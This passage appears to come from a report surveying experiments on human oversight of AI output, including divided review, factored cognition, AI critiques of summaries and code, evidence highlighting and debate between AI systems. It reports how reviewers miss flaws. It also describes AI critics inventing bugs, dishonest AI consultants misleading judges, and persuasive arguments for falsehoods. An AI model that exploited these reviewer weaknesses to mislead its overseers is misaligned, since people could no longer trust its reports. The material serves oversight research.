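Even when a summary is divided into clauses, an annotator checking one clause about a story may have to search 5,200 words for the relevant passage. Krishna and colleagues therefore tested whether highlighting helped. They used 50 clauses in which they had changed a name or reversed the meaning, and 50 that they had left unchanged.

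Annotators judged 93% of clauses correctly without highlights and 92% with them, whether software or the researchers had chosen the highlights. Highlights saved time at first. For the first five clauses of a summary, the median time per clause was 116 seconds without highlights, 85 seconds with the software's and 60 seconds with the researchers'. Over all clauses, the medians were lower, at 41, 48 and 40 seconds respectively, presumably because annotators got to know the story as they worked.

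The annotators found highlights most useful when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source closely. An unsupported clause has no passage to highlight, so the annotators had to search the source before they could confidently reject it. Three of the five annotators who answered a questionnaire said highlights could not replace reading the whole source, and the other two said highlights were sometimes enough for the stories.

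If each judge needs to read the story, that limits how widely an organization can spread the work. One person can read the story once and judge all 23 clauses of a summary. If 23 people judge one clause each, they will read about 120,000 words between them.

### Supervising summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, divided the source as well. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels and other books in stages:

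1. Software cut the book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one.
2. The model took these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and summarized each group, which left about 20 summaries.
3. The model repeated this, usually twice more, until it had one summary of the whole book.

At each stage, the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book for context. People supervised single tasks from this process. They read one passage or one group of summaries, then either wrote a summary of it or chose the better of two written by the model. The researchers trained the model on these human-written summaries and choices.

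Dividing books into parts saved a great deal of time. People took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single task on part of a book. In the time needed to collect 100,000 answers about parts of books, the researchers could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

They then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book in full and rated the model's summaries, so this final check did not depend on dividing the books into parts. The readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5. On average, though, they rated the model's summaries well below human ones.

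GPT-3 is long out of date, so these scores are a poor guide to how well AI summarizes books now. The experiment still shows that people can train a model to write some good book summaries without reading the books themselves. It doesn't show how much worse those summaries are than the ones a comparable model would write if people supervised it on whole books, because that supervision would have been too expensive.

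### How errors built up between levels

Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. They told people to judge each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which at the higher stages was a set of AI summaries. If one of those wrongly reported that a character had died, a later summary that repeated the death would count as accurate.

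One mistake came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone supervising the next stage would have had no reason to doubt that he had proposed.

Important details could also disappear. If each of four rounds of summarizing has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail reaches the final summary only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Gradual developments are even easier to lose. A novel may hint at growing resentment in thirty places, each too minor to include in a summary of its chapter, even though the resentment is a main theme of the book. A reviewer checking a single chapter summary would not be wrong to accept it without the hint.

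People also agreed less about the model's summaries when it worked from less coherent summaries. Wu and colleagues suggest that supervisors could have consulted the original text when something looked contradictory or confusing, but did not try this, partly because their models could process only a limited amount of text at once.

Summarizing a book in stages makes some errors easier to trace. If the final summary contains a suspicious fact, a reader can look for it in the summaries one level below, then in those below them, and finally in the original passage. This takes a few short readings instead of a whole book. It works less well for omissions, because a reader has to suspect that something is missing before looking for it.

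### Splitting a code change in two

Code reviewers catch a smaller share of defects in large changes, so splitting a change might help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested this by having 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students review about 100 changed lines in a simple version of Pac-Man. The changes were meant to give one enemy new behavior and to reorganize some code that all the enemies shared.

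Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and half received a separate pull request for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one:

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

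Splitting the change did not increase the number of defects found. Slightly fewer were found, but the gap of about seven percentage points (three defects out of 42) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The margin of error is about 21 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The researchers were surprised and suggest several explanations. The change may have been small enough to manage even when mixed. Splitting might help more with larger changes, or when someone has to review many changes in a day. The participants did not regularly develop the game, and those who do might have found the mixed change more confusing. Switching between two pull requests may also have used up any time the split saved.

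The model of limited time could also explain this result. Both groups had the same lines to review and spent about the same time on them, so the time per line hardly differed. If reviewers miss defects because they spend too little time on each line, dividing the lines differently won't help unless it leads them to spend longer.

The drop in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the researchers made several comparisons and did not adjust for this. They also count a higher number of suggested improvements as a benefit of splitting the material, although that difference was not significant (p = 0.4).

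If splitting the change did prevent false alarms, it may have done so by encouraging people to look beyond the part they were judging. Screen recordings show that people with the split change opened related files more often than people with the mixed change, to see how the code fitted together. One person with the mixed change wrongly objected that only one class used a certain method. Opening the other classes that used it would have shown the mistake.

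### One step at a time

Yeadon and colleagues divided the material much more finely. In one condition of their physics experiment, the eight AI reviewers saw a solution only up to the current step and had to decide whether that step introduced the first error. The researchers counted the whole solution as flagged if a reviewer objected to any step.

The reviewers did slightly worse when they saw solutions in smaller parts than when they saw them whole. They missed 42% of flawed solutions instead of 38%, and identified the exact step with the first error in 20% of them instead of 26%.

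Yeadon and colleagues point out that the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. Among the reviewers, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of sound solutions, and the weakest flagged about 82%. For a typical ten-step solution, assuming the steps are independent, these figures correspond to false-alarm rates of about 0.3% and 16% per step. A reviewer must be extremely accurate on each step for this rule to be usable.

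However, accumulated false alarms don't seem to explain why the reviewers did worse on average. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions passed. The reviewers' balanced accuracy was 0.614 and their catch rate was about 0.58, so they must have passed about 65% of sound solutions, nearly the same as the 65.5% they passed when they saw whole solutions. The weakest reviewer wrongly flagged even more sound solutions, 92%, when it saw whole solutions.

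The lower average therefore came mainly from missed errors. Reviewers probably missed them partly because they couldn't see where the argument was heading. A reviewer who sees an absurd final answer can go back and look for the mistake, but here the answer was hidden until the last step. The instructions also told reviewers to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering those steps. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the condition changed several things at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. The reviewers were also all AI systems.

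### Judges who see only a fragment

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people could solve or evaluate a complex problem even if none of them saw all of it. If it worked, people with little time or knowledge could check a long expert argument by each judging one small step.

The research organization Ought (2020) tested dividing material into smaller parts with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, with short quotations supporting each part. Another expert chose quotations to rebut it.

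The judges never saw the whole review. Some saw a smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the smaller claims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step seemed valid.

For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim, and others saw it with quotations but no smaller claims. The results were:

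| | Claim alone | With quotations | With smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 26 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim scored 55%, close to chance. The divided arguments produced better results, but mostly because they led judges to reject claims. Judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

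Requiring every step to pass can produce this pattern even when judges are fairly reliable. The full arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If each step of a sound argument independently has an 81% chance of passing, all of them pass only about 41% of the time.

The accuracy figures are also biased upward, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. It looked for rules that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. Three other rules it reported for the full arguments gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The difference between 65% and 69% is far too small to show that adding smaller claims helped. Judges of the main claim also had somewhat more text to read in the full version.

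Individual judges disagreed widely about the same step. For the full arguments, Ought collected 1,552 judgments, or about 32 for each review. The reviews were about a page long, so one person could have read each in a few minutes. Ought was testing whether the method could work at all, not trying to save time, but the amount of labor would matter for a longer document.

### What the fragments left out

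Ought examined the mistakes under one of its combining rules and found that judges often overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers, but other details in the review, such as one activist being a college graduate, showed that they were older. These details were scattered, and the expert writing the rebuttal could use only short quotations.

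The same restriction made it impossible to point out a gap in the logic. One argument showed that Ebert was glad a banned political film was spreading, but not that its politics were the reason. He was in fact praising its artistic treatment of history. Nobody could rebut the argument with a quotation, because the problem was something the review didn't say.

True claims often failed because the evidence for them was spread out. In one review, a paragraph about the film's heroine made it clear that Ebert liked the film, although no single sentence did. Such evidence is hard to divide, for much the same reason that summaries of a novel leave out growing resentment.

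The experiment can't show how well people would judge arguments in general, because Ought's own employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a small argument. Some people also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded those who said it had influenced them. No group of ordinary judges read the whole review, so it is unknown how much dividing the review reduced accuracy.

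The same organization had tried factored cognition on programming problems in 2018. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem before. Groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read what others had written. This participant made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

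### When division works

These trials suggest that division works best when a reviewer can find a flaw by comparing one part with a source they can manage to read. Suppose an AI report contains 60 sentences that each cite a different two-page document. Different people can check whether each document supports its sentence without reading the rest of the report. They will not notice if sentence 12 contradicts sentence 47, so someone else has to read the whole report and judge its consistency separately.

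The split also has to keep related material together. Two unrelated edits to a program can safely go to different reviewers, but a function and the code that calls it should go to the same reviewer. When parts depend on earlier material, reviewers need that material or a reliable way to look it up. An organization should be careful about letting an AI system choose which parts of its work reviewers see. In Ought's experiment, experts chose the quotations after reading the whole review, and judges still had trouble noticing what was missing.

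The right way to combine judgments of the parts depends on the decision. Averaging them is reasonable for comparing two AI systems over hundreds of summaries, but it is a poor way to decide whether to accept a single report that might contain one serious error. For that decision, any objection should count, but someone should recheck it before rejecting the report.

In the earlier example of a 50-part document, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% per part, rejecting every document with a flag meant rejecting 64% of sound documents and 93% of those with one flaw. If a second person rechecked every flag, withdrawing 90% of the mistaken ones and keeping 90% of the correct ones, the organization would reject about 10% of sound documents and 75% of those with one flaw. It would miss more flaws, but a rejection would be much better evidence that something was wrong. The second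 person would have only one or two flagged parts to check in a typical document, so the organization could afford a specialist for that job.

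## Trials of AI critiques, summaries and highlighting

An organization can have an AI system help one person review long material instead of dividing it among several people. A *critique* points to a possible flaw, such as a line of code that fails when a list is empty. A *summary* replaces the material with a shorter account. *Highlighting* and *retrieval* select passages for the reviewer to look at.

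These aids address different reasons that reviewers miss errors. A critique can supply knowledge the reviewer lacks, a summary reduces the reading, and highlighting reduces the searching. But saving effort doesn't always improve verdicts. In trials described earlier, highlighted passages saved annotators time at first but didn't make them more accurate. With a redesigned display of an agent's work, people caught the same number of wrong answers but were more confident when they missed one.

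### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary, for example, said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some reviewers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by an AI model and could adopt any of them with a click. Reviewers had no time limit.

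People had written some of the summaries to mislead, hiding a flaw in each. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The margin of error on this gap is about 14 percentage points.

People with critiques might have found more flaws just because they objected to more things. To check, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 71% of the objections from people with critiques and 73% from people without, so the extra objections were about as likely to be valid as the rest. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The experiment had no set of summaries known to be sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

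McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, choosing bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, typically with five years of Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did, even though choosing bugs this way should have made the test harder for AI.

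The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. The programs were short, so 50 minutes was probably enough time to read them. A critic can help with missing knowledge in a way that extra time can't.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs. They still contained more invented bugs than critiques contractors wrote by themselves. When editing, contractors often deleted comments and less often added them.

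McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person saw the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because the 24% covers only the answers that the critic objected to. If the critic objected to half of the answers, its critiques would have led people to downgrade 12% of all the answers. Some people may also have lowered a rating because they believed a complaint that the critic had invented.

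The researchers did not test multi-file programs or bugs spread over many lines, so their results are better evidence about specialized material than about long material.

### Finding a flaw and naming it

A critic can correctly judge that a solution is wrong but point to the wrong step. A reviewer who checks that step will find no error and may then accept the solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so that researchers can measure both whether a critic recognizes a flawed solution and whether it locates the error. The subjects include medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language.

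On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but much worse at saying what the flaw was. Human experts could also find it harder to name a flaw than to detect one:

| | Correctly judged sound or flawed | Identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 58% | 34% |
| Law, single sentences | 90% | 59% |
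| Surgery, single sentences | 91% | 85% |
| Lojban, single sentences | 92% | 87% |

The surgery figures come from the majority view of three clinicians, and the other figures come from individual experts. The medical exam answers were whole solutions, but they also differed from the other material in difficulty, so the table can't show that length made them harder to judge.

Clinicians caught 44% of the flawed answers to those exam questions and wrongly rejected 8% of the sound ones. They typically spent 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet. Rejecting every answer would have been right 72% of the time, because 160 of the 222 answers were flawed. The researchers had mostly chosen questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the clinicians were reading fluent explanations of wrong answers. Some of the apparent misses may reflect differences between British medical practice and the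 American exam. Almost all the AI models did better than the clinicians on both tasks.

Reviewers had particular trouble with faulty reasoning that led to a correct conclusion. In the programming tests, experts read AI-written arguments about whether a program worked. They identified the flaw 60% of the time when an argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. An expert's answer counted as correct only if it matched another expert's, so part of the shortfall is disagreement between experts.

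Reviewers found flaws in the reasoning of 323 of 648 GPT-4 arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program. An organization that tests critics only on whether they object to the right programs could easily miss these flaws.

*FindTheFlaws* tested AI models from 2024 and early 2025, and used another AI model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw. In the physics experiment described earlier, newer models still had trouble naming the errors, even when they recognized that a solution was flawed.

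### Advice from a strong model

An AI adviser can go further than a critic and recommend a verdict. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses, whereas in ordinary consultancy researchers may assign it the wrong one. If the adviser is usually right, people can do well by always agreeing with it, so an aid is useful only if it leads to better verdicts than always agreeing would.

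In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two such aids. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The adviser was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one of which the AI model had previously answered incorrectly. They made a guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% on the first guess to 71% on the final answer, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

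According to the published counts, participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, and incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right. In 20 of their correct answers in the first group, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the figure of 72 overstates the participants' skill. In 40 others, about a fifth of the cases where the model had been wrong, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information.

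Reading arguments for both answers did not improve people's accuracy overall by a statistically significant amount. It did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 106 participants who were more committed, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed by one word, and the list included a suggestion to look up both versions of it.

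People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. They did no better than they would have by accepting every answer, although they spent about 1,700 hours on research in total if everyone took the suggested time.

The research also increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people who confirm a few of them may become more confident in its conclusion. If so, longer answers could be more misleading because they contain more statements to confirm, but the study did not vary answer length.

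Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. This group was small and separate from the randomized experiment, so its results can't show that seeing the AI's answers lowered capable people's scores.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple aids and questions with two answers, and that some participants may not have tried very hard. Better lists might help, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions in these were likely to be useful. Among the first participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. That difference disappeared in a later group, which had revised instructions and a bonus for each correct answer.

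In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggest that, on factual questions, people gained partly by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

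Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. The test had 122 questions, so people's advantage over the model was less than one question. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance.

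### Choosing what the reviewer sees

An AI system can also find evidence without recommending a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers accepted its confident verdicts and had people check the other 280 sentences.

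The researchers compared ten kinds of assistance. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quotations improved their judgments when the AI was right and did not make them worse when it was wrong. In the combined system, people judged the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest. This system judged 91.3% of all sentences correctly when people had the search results and quotations and 89.3% when they worked unaided, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. These totals imply that people correctly judged about 85% of the uncertain sentences with the evidence and 71% without it. The unaided verdicts came from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the gain.

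As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and aids that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A one-session trial could therefore be a misleading guide to how an aid will work after months of use. These raters also judged single sentences, whereas in a long document the AI might fail to find the passage that matters.

In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) built a test from collections of about 100 hours of online video. Each question required evidence from two different parts of a collection, and people or AI judges chose the better of two answers. The answers differed in visual details that the transcript didn't reveal. Three annotators judged each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their verdicts matched the intended one. Agreement among the annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.781.

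However, the annotators did not have to find the evidence in 100 hours of video. The researchers already knew which two segments contained it, an AI model picked out the key moments from those segments, and the display underlined the differences between the answers. The 93.0% therefore measures how well people judge when the relevant moments have been found for them, not whether they would notice that an important moment was missing.

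The AI judges had a harder task, because software first had to search the whole collection for them. The best one chose correctly 75.4% of the time. In about 61 of 100 wrong verdicts examined, the search had missed the deciding evidence. In another 15 or so, it had found the right half-minute of video, but the judge received only a few still frames from it and none showed the deciding moment. One question depended on an on-screen label that identified a fish as a spiny dogfish. None of the frames showed the label, but an unrelated part of the transcript named a different species, and all four leading judges chose the wrong answer.

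People who relied on the same search would probably have similar trouble. The best search method ranked both necessary segments among its top ten for only 37.9% of questions. If people saw the evidence for 38% of questions, were right 93% of the time when they saw it, and guessed when they didn't, they would be right about 66% of the time overall. If they all saw the same misleading passage, as the AI judges did with the dogfish, they might also agree closely on the wrong answer.

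In the Saunders experiment, reviewers without critiques missed 73% of the flaws that people had deliberately hidden in summaries, even though they could consult the original text. A manager who reads only the summary of a report would be even less likely to notice an omission.

An AI system can also leave out the question that matters. In another trial by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split each problem into smaller questions and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This improved accuracy on reading comprehension and factual questions, but not on any of three sets of deception problems. The researchers think the smaller questions were about the content of each conversation rather than whether someone was being deceptive.

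Longer material can make AI reviewers less reliable too. As the video collections grew from about one hour to 100 hours, all three AI judges tested became less accurate, and one fell from 73.6% to 67.5% even with the search tool. Recent tests with text found that some models miss more problems in long transcripts than in short ones, while others do about as well on both.

### Which failures a reviewer can notice

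Invented flaws are the easiest of these failures to deal with, because a critique usually points to a line or sentence that someone can check. Checking takes time, and the person needs to know enough to reject a plausible but false complaint. A programmer who doesn't know a library may not be able to tell whether a warning about it is real.

It is hard for reviewers to notice when they rely too much on an AI, because an hour of research can make a wrong answer look well supported. Researchers can detect overreliance by scoring reviewers separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. An overall score can hide the problem when the AI is usually right.

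Reviewers who see only the selected material can't detect what it omits. An organization could give a second reviewer the full original in a random sample of cases and count how often the verdict changes. This check would still miss some omissions in long material, because the second reviewer may overlook the omitted passage.

The aid may also make the same errors as the AI system that wrote the material. Saunders and colleagues used one model both to write some of the summaries and to critique them. Its critiques still helped people find flaws. People criticized 78% of the model's summaries with this help and 54% without it. But the researchers' measurements suggest that models could sometimes detect a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

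When two AI systems make the same error, a human reviewer can correct it only by knowing something that both systems lack. In the Xu study, GPT-5-mini was wrong and the majority of people were right on 8.9% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 77.8%. The best method the researchers tried reached 69.3%, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

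A good critic can lose much of its benefit if it shares gaps in knowledge with the AI system it checks. Suppose 10% of the system's reports contain a serious error and the critic catches 80% of these errors, so 2% of reports have an undetected error. If half of the errors come from a shared gap and the critic catches none of those, but still catches 80% of the rest, 6% of reports will have an undetected error. A critic from a different developer might share fewer gaps with the system, but none of these trials tested that.

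## Trials of debate between AI systems before a human judge

When an AI critic reports a flaw that a reviewer can't assess, the reviewer could let a second AI system answer the critic. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people overseeing them. A typical experiment has four steps:

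1. Researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to a debater.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. They reply to each other for a few rounds, and in some versions the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser. They assign the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge has to decide whether to believe the adviser.

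Debate could make long material easier to judge because the judge only has to settle the points the debaters disagree on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first debater goes through the function line by line to show that the value is correct. The second objects to one line, saying that the software library it relies on doesn't work that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

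If each exchange narrows the dispute to a tenth of the remaining code, three exchanges narrow it from 10,000 lines to 10. But this works only if the honest debater can find the flaw and the judge can settle the last point correctly. It also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

That assumption looks doubtful when nobody is there to expose the lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single AI system tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure of the answer, it was as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. It did relatively worse with falsehoods only when people were already confident of the truth, and reviewers of specialized material often lack that confidence.

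### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The first experiments with long texts were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words and wrote a short argument for each of two answers to a question, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to pick an answer. They could open the story but had no time to read it all.

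Workers were more accurate when they had the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help. Those who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Accuracy was 72% to 74% for those who also had the quotations, and 68% to 72% for those who had both quotations and arguments. Workers were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument for it.

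The two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. The same group therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave judges five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. With quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. These differences were not statistically significant.

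Later experiments did not let the judge open the story at all. The debaters had read it and could reveal short quotations, which software marked as genuine. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, and also tested GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only AI debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The judges chose the right answer this often:

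| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human debaters, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: AI debaters, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people (p = 0.04). The margin was the same in the later study, which used a newer AI model. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored close to the 89% that readers with access to the full text had scored on similar questions.

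The earlier judges may have gained nothing from debate because they could search the story and were already right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments. Judges who can't see the story have more to learn from a debate. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept the 21 best of 30, based on their agreement with others and the quality of their explanations.

The hidden story stands in for material that is too long to read. A manager with an hour to check a million-word agent log has to rely on extracts chosen by someone else, much like a judge who can't read the story. The story is short enough for other people to read in full, so the researchers know the right answer.

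However, a manager can read what comes before and after a quotation in the log, which these judges couldn't do. The debaters also had an easier job than they would have with a million words. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, or about 1,000 characters. That much text would be less than 0.02% of a log 200 times as long, and the debaters would have to find the right passages. None of these experiments varied the length of the story, so they don't show how quickly accuracy would fall with length.

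The judges also depended on the quotations being genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this guarantee, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. An organization would need a similar way to verify evidence, such as links from each claim to the original log entry.

### Why debate beats consultancy

Debaters can expose each other's omissions and have a reason to do so. In the Michael experiment, human consultants, who faced no opponent, deceived the judge 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

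Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening arguments. (Some verdicts had more than one problem.)

More skilled debaters might therefore help. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model select the most persuasive. With AI judges, this made verdicts more accurate in debate, where the extra skill helped the honest side more. It made them less accurate in consultancy, where a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer without being rebutted.

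The comparison with consultancy is somewhat unfair, though. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in a consultancy hears it only half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a fairer comparison called *double consultancy*, in which the judge hears from an adviser on each side but the advisers don't reply to each other. AI judges were right this often:

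| | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Accuracy was nine points higher with debate than with a single adviser on both sets of questions. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of this gain on the easier questions and a little over half on the harder ones. Accuracy was the same whether debates had one turn or two. Replies may matter more to people than to AI judges, but the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did no better when they could question the debaters.

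### Unfamiliar science

Judges who can't see a story lack information, but a person reviewing specialized work may have all the information and still not understand it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the second situation in five experiments with 507 decisions by people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules).

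The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic aircraft never existed, and would then have to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, one saying that it supported exploratory research and the other that it restricted an existing market. The false belief makes the first statement seem more plausible, but the second is correct.

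Participants chose a statement, read a debate or consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In some experiments, participants then discussed the question in small groups. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages imply these numbers of people and groups:

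| | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, simple vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

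The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates how effective debate is. Those participants happened to start well below 50%, so they would have gained about nine points by ignoring the debate and guessing. Their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so by itself it isn't clearly better than guessing.

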